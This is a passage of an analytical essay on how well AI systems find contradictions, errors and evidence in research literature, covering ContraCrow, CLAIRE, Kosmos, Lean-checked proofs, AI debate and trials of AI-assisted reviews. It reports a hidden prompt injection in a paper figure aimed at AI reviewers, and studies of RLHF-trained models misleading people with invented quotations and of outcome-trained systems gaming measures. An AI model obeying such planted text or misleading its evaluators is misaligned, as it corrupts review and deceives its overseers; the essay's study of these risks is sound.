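Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2, their question-answering system from 2024, to build a contradiction finder called ContraCrow. It extracts the claims from a paper, searches the literature for evidence against each one, and rates the claim on an 11-point scale. A rating of 8 or more counts as a contradiction.

They first tested it on statements with known answers, half true and half false. It wrongly flagged 7% of the true statements, and 88% of its flags were right. Its overall accuracy was 73%, which implies it caught only about 53% of the false statements.

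The team then ran ContraCrow on 3,180 claims from 93 randomly chosen biology papers, and it flagged about 218 of them (6.85%). A false-alarm rate of 7% would have produced 223 flags even if the literature contradicted none of the claims. But experts checked 100 of the flagged claims and agreed with ContraCrow on 70, which would put the false-alarm rate nearer 2%. Either ContraCrow raises fewer false alarms on real papers than it did on the test statements, or the experts agreed too readily.

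These experts had read ContraCrow's reasoning, so the team ran another test to see whether it had swayed them. Experts received the same 15 passages as the system, without its reasoning, and decided whether the passages contradicted a claim. They agreed with one another on 75.5% of claims but with ContraCrow on 60.4%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that ContraCrow was overconfident. The experts may also have overlooked some contradictions, because finding one is harder than confirming one. Experts confirmed 70% of the claims ContraCrow rated 8 and 70% of those it rated 9 or 10, so its ratings didn't help to sort good flags from bad.

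Even a real contradiction shows only that two papers disagree. For example, a 2010 study linked the protein LEF1 to longer survival in people with colorectal cancer, and a 2011 study linked it to shorter survival. ContraCrow can present both findings together, but someone still has to decide which to believe, and the tests of weighing evidence suggest that models are much less reliable at that.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

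*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search. Its system, CLAIRE, takes one fact, looks for anything in Wikipedia that contradicts it, and shows the evidence to a person. In one case, an article said a French nobleman received a title in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation 23 years earlier.

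CLAIRE flagged possible contradictions in 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. The other 21 were false alarms. That is only about 3% of the facts without a confirmed contradiction, but nearly half of the flags, because real contradictions were about as rare. The confirmed cases make up 3.3% of the sample, and the true share is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some.

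Checking 44 flags is easy, but the team's estimates imply that the whole encyclopedia contains about 2.4 billion facts, of which CLAIRE would flag around 151 million. At one minute per flag, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need over 1,200 years to check them all. A search can therefore produce more findings than people can verify, even if each one is quick to check.

Software can't yet take over the checking. The team built a test from 955 facts, about a third of which Wikipedia contradicts elsewhere. Given one contradicted and one uncontradicted fact, the best automatic system picked out the contradicted one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are also imperfect. The annotators relied on evidence that CLAIRE had found, so if it missed a contradiction, they would probably have labelled the fact consistent.

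Semnani and colleagues also tested whether CLAIRE helps people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another article with any other tools, including chatbots. They identified 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. This supports the user claim, though eight people is a small sample. The team also chose articles that it knew contained several inconsistencies. On a typical article, the editors would probably have seen more false alarms for each real inconsistency.

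### Mistakes in published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and invalid proofs, in 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers. A second GPT-5 call rechecked each reported mistake and discarded apparent false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

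The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. High precision is easier to achieve in papers than on Wikipedia because mistakes are so common. All 316 came from papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision on other papers may differ. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 potentially serious, and the checker had marked 62 of those as serious.

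To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, doing best on mathematical errors (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%). If its precision and recall were the same on all 2,500 papers, the true average would be:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes per paper

This is a rough estimate, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

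In an older and much smaller test of recall, Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers in 2024, and models found seven, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). With so few papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 81%. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) instead measured how far a model's review score fell when researchers added a flaw to a paper. The model marked papers down heavily for overclaiming, but a lower score doesn't show readers where the flaw is, so they have nothing to check.

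Some errors are much rarer than those in Bianchi and colleagues' study. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. His team used AI to distinguish invented references from badly formatted ones. About one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

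The method's false-alarm rate in 2023 was at most one in 2,828 papers, which is what it would be if every paper flagged that year was a false alarm. That is too low to explain the 2026 figure, unless the rate rose after 2023. By comparison, a 1% rate would have produced about 28 false alarms for every real case in 2023. A low rate is achievable here because someone can look up whether a reference exists.

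Authors can also try to manipulate an automated reader. Retraction Watch describes a paper with a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to be favourable, placed in a figure in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. The same trick might work on a system that searches for errors.

### Fifteen hundred papers in one run

A research report is harder to check than a list of errors because some of its statements interpret others. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from Edison Scientific. Given a dataset and a goal, the system repeatedly analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its final reports cites a paper or the code behind it, so a reader can trace it.

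To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge each one. The percentages imply the following counts:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos's developers chose the three reports and invited the evaluators. They call the reports representative and the evaluators independent. The evaluators did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each result or find support for it themselves, so Kosmos's reasoning was less likely to sway them than ContraCrow's was to sway its experts.

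The overall accuracy of 79.4% depends on the mix of statements, more than half of which came from data analysis. Accuracy was lowest for synthesis statements, the type closest to what Ought meant by evaluating evidence. There were only 19 of these, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 80%, but the gap between them and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

One Kosmos run shows how synthesis can go wrong. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and its results closely matched those of a human team's unpublished study. It then ruled out a competing explanation of how the brain makes some of these chemicals. But testing that explanation would have required measurements over time, and the data recorded only the amount of each chemical. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion isn't definitive.

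They also estimate how long a person would need to do the same work, allowing 15 minutes per paper and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, at 174 working hours a month:

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 4.1 months

This supports the volume claim, although a person might have reached the same findings with far fewer papers. Academic groups collaborating with the company put the figure at 6.1 months and reported that longer runs produced more valuable findings. Their reports support the accuracy claim less strongly, because the judges were collaborators and more findings can include more false ones.

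### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in full formal detail, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If a sign error breaks the argument, the kernel rejects the proof, however well written the proof is.

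Unless Lean's kernel has a bug, any proof it accepts establishes the formal theorem. The false-alarm rate is therefore close to zero, so accepted proofs can be trusted however rare correct ones are. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 open problems and writes 400 correct proofs and 3,600 wrong ones. Lean would reject all the wrong proofs. If human referees accepted all the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, they would let through 180 wrong proofs, almost a third of all the proofs they accepted.

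On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

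The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

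People have to check results that lack a formal proof, and they have limited time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results.

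A challenge called First Proof also showed that a proof can look right and be wrong. In February, OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems from the challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several of the challenge's proposed solutions that had at first seemed credible.

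Models may be able to write many of the missing formal proofs themselves. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

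A formal theorem may not mean what its author claims. If someone defines a class of objects so strictly that nothing belongs to it, any statement about all its members is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. An author could also add the hardest part of the argument as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but a mathematician has to judge whether the definitions are right. That usually takes much less reading than checking the whole proof.

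Lean also does not show that a result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a formal proof of each result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A similar mistake about novelty occurred in 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of open Erdős problems had missed. The literature search was still successful. The papers were hard to find, but a mathematician could then read them and confirm that they contained the solutions.

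### Why a drug trial can't have a Lean proof

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In a drug trial, the premises include claims about the world, such as that the investigators assigned patients at random and reported every outcome they measured. Lean could verify the arithmetic of a meta-analysis but not the numbers it uses. A formally verified average of the 50 small sleep-remedy trials would still show about 20 minutes of extra sleep from a remedy that does nothing.

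A conclusion drawn from trials is uncertain even when all the numbers are right, because a new trial can overturn a reasonable reading of the previous ten. Later observations cannot overturn a valid proof.

Some parts of a review have definite answers. Software can confirm that a reference exists or that a reported percentage is possible with the stated number of patients, and a person can compare an extracted number with the original paper. These checks remove bad inputs before anyone weighs the evidence. But when a system concludes that the evidence as a whole is of low certainty, a reader can't confirm this by looking up a single passage.

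## Experiments on judging analysis one cannot redo

A doctor who doubts a review of five trials can read all five. If a model has weighed a thousand papers for her, she can't repeat the work, so she has to decide on other grounds whether to believe its conclusion. How well people do this matters for the user claim because, unless a model is almost always right, its benefit to them depends partly on whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

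### Choosing between experts

Patients and jurors have the same problem with human experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments by people who know the field, including formal qualifications;
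- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman doubts that laypeople can often judge the arguments directly, since they seldom know whether the technical premises are true. But they can notice if one of two experts answers every objection and the other answers none. He treats this as a sign, though not proof, of greater expertise, and warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect good coaching. Fluency is an even poorer guide with a language model, which can write a polished defence of either side on request.

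Agreement from a second expert may add nothing either. Suppose expert X would endorse a certain claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Someone who started with even odds and hears X endorse the claim should now put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. If expert Y then agrees with X, Goldman's analysis multiplies those odds by:

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

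If Y is a devoted follower who agrees 90% of the time either way, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If Y would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 30% of the time when it is false, the odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. So Y's agreement is evidence only if Y might have noticed X's mistake. Repeated runs of one model resemble the devoted follower, and even models from different companies share many errors.

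A model's test scores are its nearest equivalent to a qualification, but they are a weaker guide to its reliability than a medical degree is to a doctor's. A doctor who can find a figure in a paper will rarely invent one that isn't there, but Llama 3.1 70B both found figures and invented them in the tests of long reading.

Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A language model has no financial interest of its own, but its developer wants customers, and training on human ratings may teach the model to please people. Users can rarely find out how much such training shaped a particular answer.

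Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named, and an astronomer who is right again and again must know something. Forecasting tournaments give AI systems such a record. But a good record on elections and share prices is only weak evidence that a system weighs clinical trials well.

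### Learning an adviser's record

People also have to learn the record before they can use it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they learn it from their own conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were so hard that students in a pilot got only 47% right. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer, some always for the wrong one, and others for each half the time.

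Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table gives how often the assistant persuaded them:

| | Assistant with a perfect record | Assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Without the answers, people were no better at resisting the assistant that had misled them every time. They tended to trust the assistants from the start and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, they relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% versus 65%).

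Researchers who use a tool daily get much more experience with it than five short conversations provide, and someone who knows a field will catch some errors without being told. But a person who uses a model to weigh a large literature seldom learns the right answer later, so long experience may not teach them how reliable the model is. They would need published results showing how the model did on similar questions, from testers who knew the answers.

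### Checking the steps

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper on Goldman's question, accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, because they lack the training. They may still be able to settle small parts of it. A human expert's reasoning is mostly hidden, but developers can build a system that records every intermediate step, so a person can inspect them one at a time.

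Process supervision trains or checks a system on its steps, while outcome supervision uses only its final results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of a system that advises a business on products, trades and hiring. Outcome supervision would train the system on later profits, so it would learn to choose actions that look good in hindsight. Process supervision would train it to imitate actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly.

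Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes two arguments for the approach. One is that some tasks, including long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, have no outcome to train on, or none that arrives in time. The other is that the approach is safer, because a powerful system trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it, while a system built from steps that people understand has less opportunity to do so. The idea did not begin with Ought. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who cited Ought's work, said he got it mainly from the researcher Paul Christiano.

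Some early evidence came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained to score solutions step by step was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. It adds that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics, where it is often harder to tell whether a step is right.

Ought tried the approach on questions about scientific papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes the procedure:

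1. A developer starts with a very simple way of splitting up the task.
2. The developer compares the system's answers with answers known to be right.
3. For each wrong answer, the developer looks through the recorded steps to find the one that failed.
4. The developer splits that step further or improves it in some other way, and repeats the process.

The gains came mostly from helping the model use long texts better. The procedure also needs known answers at step 2, so a developer can refine it only on questions that people have already settled and must hope it works on the rest.

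*Factored Verification* (2023) applied a similar idea to summaries. A model was given a question and the abstracts of eight papers, and wrote a summary that answered the question. Further model calls split the summary into claims, checked each one, and revised the summary where a check had found a fault. For every model in the study, the method detected fewer invented statements after revision, but a significant number remained. The number detected would also fall if the revisions only made false claims harder for the checker to notice, so a person has to check some of the revised summaries against the abstracts.

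Checking steps also misses faults in the plan. The model that counted 50 favourable sleep-remedy trials against 10 unfavourable ones may have read all 60 correctly, in which case someone who checked each reading would find no errors. Its mistake was to count the trials instead of asking which ones had hidden the treatment. A supervisor who looks at the plan could catch that, but the theory of process supervision assumes that the supervisor knows how to weigh evidence, and a layperson may not.

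### What a clean sample rules out

Nobody can check every step if there are 10,000 of them. A natural shortcut is to check some at random.

Suppose a report contains 10,000 statements, and a reader checks 60 of them and finds no errors. If a share e of the statements is wrong, the chance of this result is:

(1 − e)^60

At an error rate of 5%, the chance of a sample with no errors is 4.6%, so such a sample makes a rate much above 5% unlikely. It doesn't rule out a rate just below 5%, which would mean almost 500 wrong statements. In general, n checks without an error rule out rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

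| Statements checked, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong statements this allows | Chance that the sample includes one particular statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 | 10% |

The last column shows the more serious problem. A conclusion may depend on one statement, such as the claim that the largest trial hid which patients got the drug. If that statement is false, a random sample of 60 will almost certainly miss it. The reader would have to check 9,500 statements to have a 95% chance of catching it.

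Working backwards from the conclusion is better. In a meta-analysis, software can remove each study in turn and recalculate the result, and the reader can then check every statement about the studies whose removal changes it. Checking 20 such studies might take a day or two. This still doesn't catch errors of omission. A trial that the system wrongly rejected during screening doesn't appear in the report, so the reader also has to sample the rejected records.

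All of this assumes that a reader who looks at a false statement will recognise it as false.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and so direct the judge's attention to them. In 2022, Ought planned to try this on scientific claims.

Suppose one model produces a 1,000-step argument that a drug works, and one step is wrong. If an opposing model can point to that step, the judge has to check only that one. If the opponent can detect that the conclusion is false but hasn't yet found the error, it could request a statement of what the first 500 steps establish, identify which half goes wrong, and keep halving. Ten rounds would narrow 1,000 steps to one.

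But this works only if the opponent can tell at each round which half contains the error. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw. The opponent could then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. If the judge believes every long argument that nobody has refuted, dishonest ones will be rewarded, while rejecting them all would also reject sound analyses of a thousand papers, which are the reason for using a model.

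The rules for AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) required them to be concise and set a hard word limit. Debaters could concede smaller points but not their answer. A word limit stops debaters from overwhelming their opponents with claims, but it also prevents them from presenting a case that rests on hundreds of studies.

### Debates with human judges

Early experiments used questions about stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued for different answers before judges who did not have the full text, then debated again with their positions swapped. The researchers concluded that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. This is encouraging because it suggests that when both sides argue more skillfully, the honest side benefits more. But the debaters could find the answers in the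 story, whereas a question about a drug may depend on studies that conflict.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closer to scientific evidence by using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds of discussion, and judged it again. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim. In others, a single copy argued for an answer picked at random, so it was wrong about half the time. The models had relevant sources to cite.

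The last two rows of this table combine results that the researchers report separately for people who began by agreeing with the adviser and people who didn't:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, when it argued for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, when it argued for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

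Debate did better than a single adviser that was as likely to be wrong as right. But the adviser strongly influenced people whether it was right or wrong. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, one that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would have done better than debate. Debate is therefore most useful when users have little idea whether the adviser is right, which is usually the case when they can't redo the analysis.

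Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, though the smaller figure could be due to chance. Debate also left people less overconfident. Their final answers had a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after a single adviser, though always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Since the researchers measured improvement from each person's first answer, the results don't show whether the judges would have gained as much from spending the same 11 minutes with the sources.

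A later experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found a larger gain from a lower starting point, with human judges' accuracy rising from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit carried over, although the researchers claim it did. Together, the two experiments suggest that debate helps people somewhat but leaves them wrong on 30% to 42% of questions.

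AI judges could take over some of this work, but results so far are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of a weaker judge with stronger debaters on code and logic problems, where software can confirm the answer. One model proposed a solution and another criticised it. Debate helped in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judge checked much less itself once a critic had spoken.

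Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. This suggests that readers could take the easy precaution of asking a second model for its strongest objection and then looking up the passage it cites. The experiment doesn't show whether this works for a judgement about evidence that software can't confirm.

### Training on approval

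Experiments on debate test whether people can reach the truth with help. Other experiments measure how often a model can convince people of something false, and whether ordinary training makes this worse. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people will rate highly, and the main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

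In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. The models either answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more if they judged correctly.

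| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | People's error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, though the answers were hardly more often correct. Each question had two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. Some of the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective quotations, and some wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed harder ones.

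Training that leads people to accept more of a model's wrong answers would also undermine spot checks. People accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained with the reward model made for the task, and 65.1% after. If a checker accepts 65% of false statements, finding no errors in 60 checks limits the error rate only to 14%, compared with 5% for a checker who catches every error.

There are good reasons to doubt that normal training has this effect. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training code cut each story to under 500 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. The critics reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and full stories.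 Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was learning to mislead, but they did not repeat the human part of the study. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic human evaluation.

The critics are probably right that the study offers little evidence about how often well-run training makes models misleading, but it is still informative about what happens when a judge can't see the evidence. A reader who rates a model's review of a thousand papers without reading any of them is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story. If developers train on such ratings, they should expect reviews that sound better but are no more accurate. Ratings from people who have checked the sources would reward the model for getting the answer right.

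### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive leading models have become. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with members of the public. In most conversations, the persuader tried to win people over to a position on a British policy issue. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

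The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

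The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

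The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. By the researchers' figures, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Length, speed and the number of claims also changed together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

The accuracy results are more worrying for anyone who relies on readers' ratings. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this fading does not protect a doctor who acts on a review the same week.

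These conversations were about policy, the AI had instructions to persuade, and most of the questions had no correct answer. A research tool has different instructions, and its users are usually more careful. But a review based on a thousand papers contains many claims, and readers who respond to the number of claims will rate it above a shorter, sounder one. OpenScholar's judges, for example, most often gave coverage as their reason.

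Testers can make ratings more informative by comparing reviews of similar length, giving readers time to open the sources, and planting a known number of false claims in each review. The number of planted claims that readers catch would show how far to trust their opinion of the rest of the review.

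## Trials and observation of people using these systems

A doctor who can't tell a good AI review from a bad one may still make better decisions with AI reviews than without them, if the reviews are usually right and she would otherwise have guessed. Researchers therefore have to test the user claim by comparing people who have a system with similar people who don't. When 70% of doctors choose the right treatment after using a tool, the tool helped them if only 60% would have done so without it, but harmed them if 80% would have.

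Researchers should also assign the tool at random, because people who choose to use one may differ in skill from those who don't. And they have to score people's conclusions, not only their speed or satisfaction.

### Two reviews of one question

In early 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, had two junior researchers separately review how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One used Elicit, a similar search tool called Consensus, Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4, while the other used no AI. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, give the hours that each researcher recorded:

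| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for papers | 23 | 16 |
| Choosing which to include | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing up the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted researcher finished a first draft in 63.5 hours, 36% less than the other researcher's 99.5. But the government departments that requested the reviews thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and the extra revision reduced the time saved to 23%.

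The AI-assisted researcher also considered fewer papers, with a longlist of 35 compared with 77. Egan and colleagues suggest that the tools' summaries made it easier to see at a glance which papers were relevant. This researcher spent less time on the review and didn't read more widely, even though a model can process more than a person can.

The final lists had 22 and 20 papers, with only four in common. Each review described six ways technology affects growth, and the team judged four of the six similar in theme. The team used a loose standard for similarity. It matched one pair because both concerned costs, although the human-only review found that large firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs, particularly for small firms. A minister deciding which firms to support might draw different lessons from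 the two findings.

Claude usually sorted papers correctly but made some mistakes. For example, it missed that one study covered the UK, because the paper mentioned the UK only in a footnote. It was more reliable when given one paper at a time than when given a list of summaries, which fits the results of the aggregation tests.

Each group had only one person, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the tools, and Egan and colleagues call the study a case study. Some of those judging the drafts knew which researcher had used AI, and no one had an independent answer to check the conclusions against. The study is therefore some evidence that AI saves time, but hardly any for or against the user claim. Its results may also not apply to other kinds of review. Avis and colleagues (2026), who study AI tools for rapid reviews in international development, point out that the norms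 of evidence synthesis in that field differ significantly from those in health research.

### Looking for errors in published studies

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial that did score accuracy. The trial assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science article with its data and computer code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results by running the code, find errors in the code or data, and propose two further analyses to test whether the findings held up. The organisers knew of coding errors in some articles but had not made them public, so neither the participants nor ChatGPT could look them up.

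The trial had three groups. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and could not read the article or look at the code themselves. This put them in much the same position as someone who relies on a model's account of papers they haven't read.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
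| Average minutes taken, if they succeeded | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Teams that proposed two good further analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Access to ChatGPT had no measurable benefit. AI-assisted teams were no faster than human-only teams and found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the article's claims). AI-led teams did much worse than both in most respects.

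ChatGPT may have made people worse at finding major errors, but the trial doesn't establish this. The number found varied widely among human-only teams (a standard deviation of 2.6 around a mean of 1.7), so a few very successful teams may account for much of the gap. Brodeur and colleagues also calculated the share of known errors each team missed. Their figures imply about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams, and the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

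Participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether ChatGPT saved time. In focus groups held in 2025, AI-assisted participants said that it had sped up their work, although their group had taken slightly longer on average to reproduce the results.

Participants got no extra reward for doing well, since all of them could become co-authors whatever their team's results. Some may have made less effort than they would in their own research, especially if they felt the result was ChatGPT's responsibility. The events took place between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. Its design is still a good model for testing current systems.

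### What newer agents change

By 2026, AI agents could reproduce most results on their own. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial with 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Five people each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using a coding agent running GPT-5.4 for five of the papers and no AI for the other five. They had up to three hours per paper.

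Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the time limit and no sessions with AI did. In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent did everything itself once the person had started it. That is a large improvement on the AI-led teams of 2024, though the two studies used different papers.

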